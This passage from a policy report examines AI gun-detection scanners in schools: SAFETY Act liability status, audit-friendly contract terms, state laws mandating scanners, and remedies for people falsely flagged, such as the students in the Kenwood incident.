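Some suppliers advertise a federal status that limits their liability if their technology fails. DHS, the TSA's parent department, awards it under the SAFETY Act of 2002, which aims to encourage companies to develop technology against terrorism. According to DHS, the main form of the status, called Designation, caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry and allows claims only in federal court.

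If DHS required $10 million of insurance and an attack caused $50 million of harm, victims could recover at most $10 million from the seller. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) explains that Designation also rules out punitive damages, and that Certification, a higher level, adds a defence normally associated with government contractors. As of late 2015, no court had tested these protections.

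The protections apply only to claims connected with an act of terrorism. They would not limit a claim by a pupil whom the police handcuffed because of a false alarm.

The status is also easy to mistake for a test result. When ZeroEyes received full Designation, it said in an announcement carried by Defense and Munitions that only thoroughly tested technologies with proven effectiveness receive it. The company added that the status removes all its customers' liability to third parties for claims resulting from terrorism. DHS tells applicants that neither Designation nor Certification is an endorsement, and forbids them to refer to the Act in misleading ways. For federal purchases, a standard clause prevents agencies from substituting the status for their own evaluation of the product, according to SamSearch, a site about government contracts. Schools would be wise to follow the same rule,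 and could ask to see the several years of test evidence that ZeroEyes says it gave DHS.

### Contract terms that make an audit possible

An operator can require much of this information from a supplier, but it has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The wording in this table is illustrative.

| Subject | Wording that gives little protection | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and images | The supplier provides reports on request | The operator can export every flag, score, setting change and reviewer's decision, including for a year after the contract ends |
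| Software changes | The supplier may update the product at any time | The supplier gives 14 days' notice, describes the change and keeps the old version available for tests |
| Testing | Testing requires the supplier's consent | The operator and its auditor may run seeded tests whenever they choose |
| Publication | All performance data are confidential | The operator may publish error rates, but not details that would help an attacker |
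| Error limits | The product offers "industry-leading accuracy" | If the product exceeds a stated miss rate or false alarm rate, the operator may cancel and owe nothing for later years |
| Indemnity | The supplier pays if a defect in the software causes a loss | The supplier pays a stated share of any claim that follows a false alarm its reviewers confirmed |

The operator should insist on access to the decisions of the supplier's reviewers. Without that access, a school that uses a remote monitoring centre can count the false alarms that reach it but not the real guns that reviewers wrongly dismissed.

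Confidentiality terms also affect outsiders. In August 2023, Murphy filed a request under Maryland's public records law for materials on Baltimore County's use of Omnilert (*Omnilert Information Request*, 2023). A district can make such requests easier to answer by agreeing with the supplier in advance on which documents are public.

An operator that can't cancel its contract can lose a lot of money. Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 over four years. At that price, a district that couldn't cancel and stopped using the system after one year would still owe $210,000, assuming equal annual payments.

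The supplier will reasonably want protection against losing a contract through bad luck. If the operator may cancel when the scanner misses even one of 59 test items, a scanner with a true miss rate of only 1% has a 45% chance of failing (1 − 0.99^59). If the contract instead allows up to two misses in 124 trials, the same scanner has about a 13% chance of failing, while a scanner that misses 5% of items still has less than a 5% chance of passing. Both sides benefit from the longer test, and the extra 65 passes take about an hour at one a minute.

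An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If the supplier's indemnity covers only losses caused by a defect, the operator has to prove that there was one, which may be impossible without knowing what the software reacted to. An indemnity that applies whenever the supplier's reviewers confirm a false alarm avoids that dispute, because both sides can check the log for the confirmation. The operator should also check whether the contract requires it to indemnify the supplier, which could leave taxpayers paying the supplier's legal costs.

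### State laws that require or fund scanners

A state can take the first decision, whether to screen for weapons, away from schools. By March 2026, Georgia's House had passed a bill that would require weapons detection in all public schools, and lawmakers in South Carolina and Rhode Island had proposed similar bills, according to Blad. The Georgia bill would allow ordinary metal detectors and handheld wands, but lawmakers mostly discussed the newer systems. A Tennessee legislator had proposed grants for pilot programs the year before.

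Chuck Efstration, who sponsored the bill in Georgia, called it reasonable even if the systems have limits. He argued that courthouses also have scanners, even though an attacker might get in another way. Supporters can point to successes such as one in March 2026, when Nashville police arrested a student after a detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack.

Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, objects that states may pay for the equipment but ignore the continuing costs of software, maintenance and staff. Georgia's lawmakers said districts could use existing safety grants, but an official in Cobb County, which has 109 schools, replied that many districts had already committed that money to school police.

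If the law requires schools to have scanners, lawmakers should answer for that decision, while schools still answer for the sensitivity setting and the searches. That is unfair to a school without enough guards to search everyone the scanner flags, because the school may lower the sensitivity to keep the queue moving and then get blamed when the scanner misses something.

Blad's account of the bills mentions no duty to report detection or false alarm rates, and no federal agency tracks where schools use these systems. Maryland has ordered a study, though it does not require scanners. A state that pays for equipment could make each district publish one page a year showing how many people entered, how many the system flagged, how many of those flagged were searched, what guards found, and the results of the latest seeded test. The operators best placed to do this already collect most of these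 figures.

### What a flagged person should be able to get

Visitors should know before they reach the door that the operator uses automated screening, what happens after a flag, and whom to contact about it. After a flag, they should be able to get a record of the time, the device, the stated reason and how the flag was resolved. For most bag checks, providing the record on request is enough, since a busy school can't hand out hundreds of letters every morning. The operator should provide it automatically if anyone uses force, calls the police or makes the visitor leave.

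Allen received some of this. Officers showed him the picture that had led to the search, and the school's letter to families offered counselling, according to Hindustan Times. But he told a local television station that the school had never apologised and had said only that it was protocol, according to *AI zamijenio čips za pištolj, teško naoružana policija okružila učenika*, a Croatian news report in Dalmacija Danas. More than a year after the incident, Omnilert said in its statement on the lawsuit that it was "truly sorry". The complaint also alleges that the principal and the school's police officer exchanged laughing messages about the mistake.

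An apology is easy to give, but a correction can matter more. The Kenwood students said there were rumours at school that they had been carrying weapons. The district could have offered each of them a written statement, to share as they wished, that the flag was false and officers had found no weapon. A shop can make the equivalent correction by deleting a wrong watchlist entry and notifying every branch that received it.

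The operator should also name an official who can order a test, change the setting or switch the system off. A complaints clerk without those powers can only pass on the supplier's answer. The official should look into repeated flags without waiting for a complaint. If a scanner flagged 5% of pupils purely at random each day, about 75 in 1,000 would have three or more flags in 20 school days, so three flags may be due to chance. A pupil with eight flags in that time almost certainly has something that sets off the scanner, and staff can look for it with repeat scans.

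Some complaints need a reviewer from outside the organisation. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the Kenwood incident independently, and the district had to reply in writing by 9 January, according to The Baltimore Banner. The students are seeking compensation through the courts. A private stadium or shop may have no such body above it, but it could appoint an outside reviewer with access to its logs and the power to award modest compensation.

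None of this works if the evidence has been deleted. An operator that deletes images quickly to protect privacy should let flagged people ask, before they leave the building, to have their images kept until any complaint is closed.
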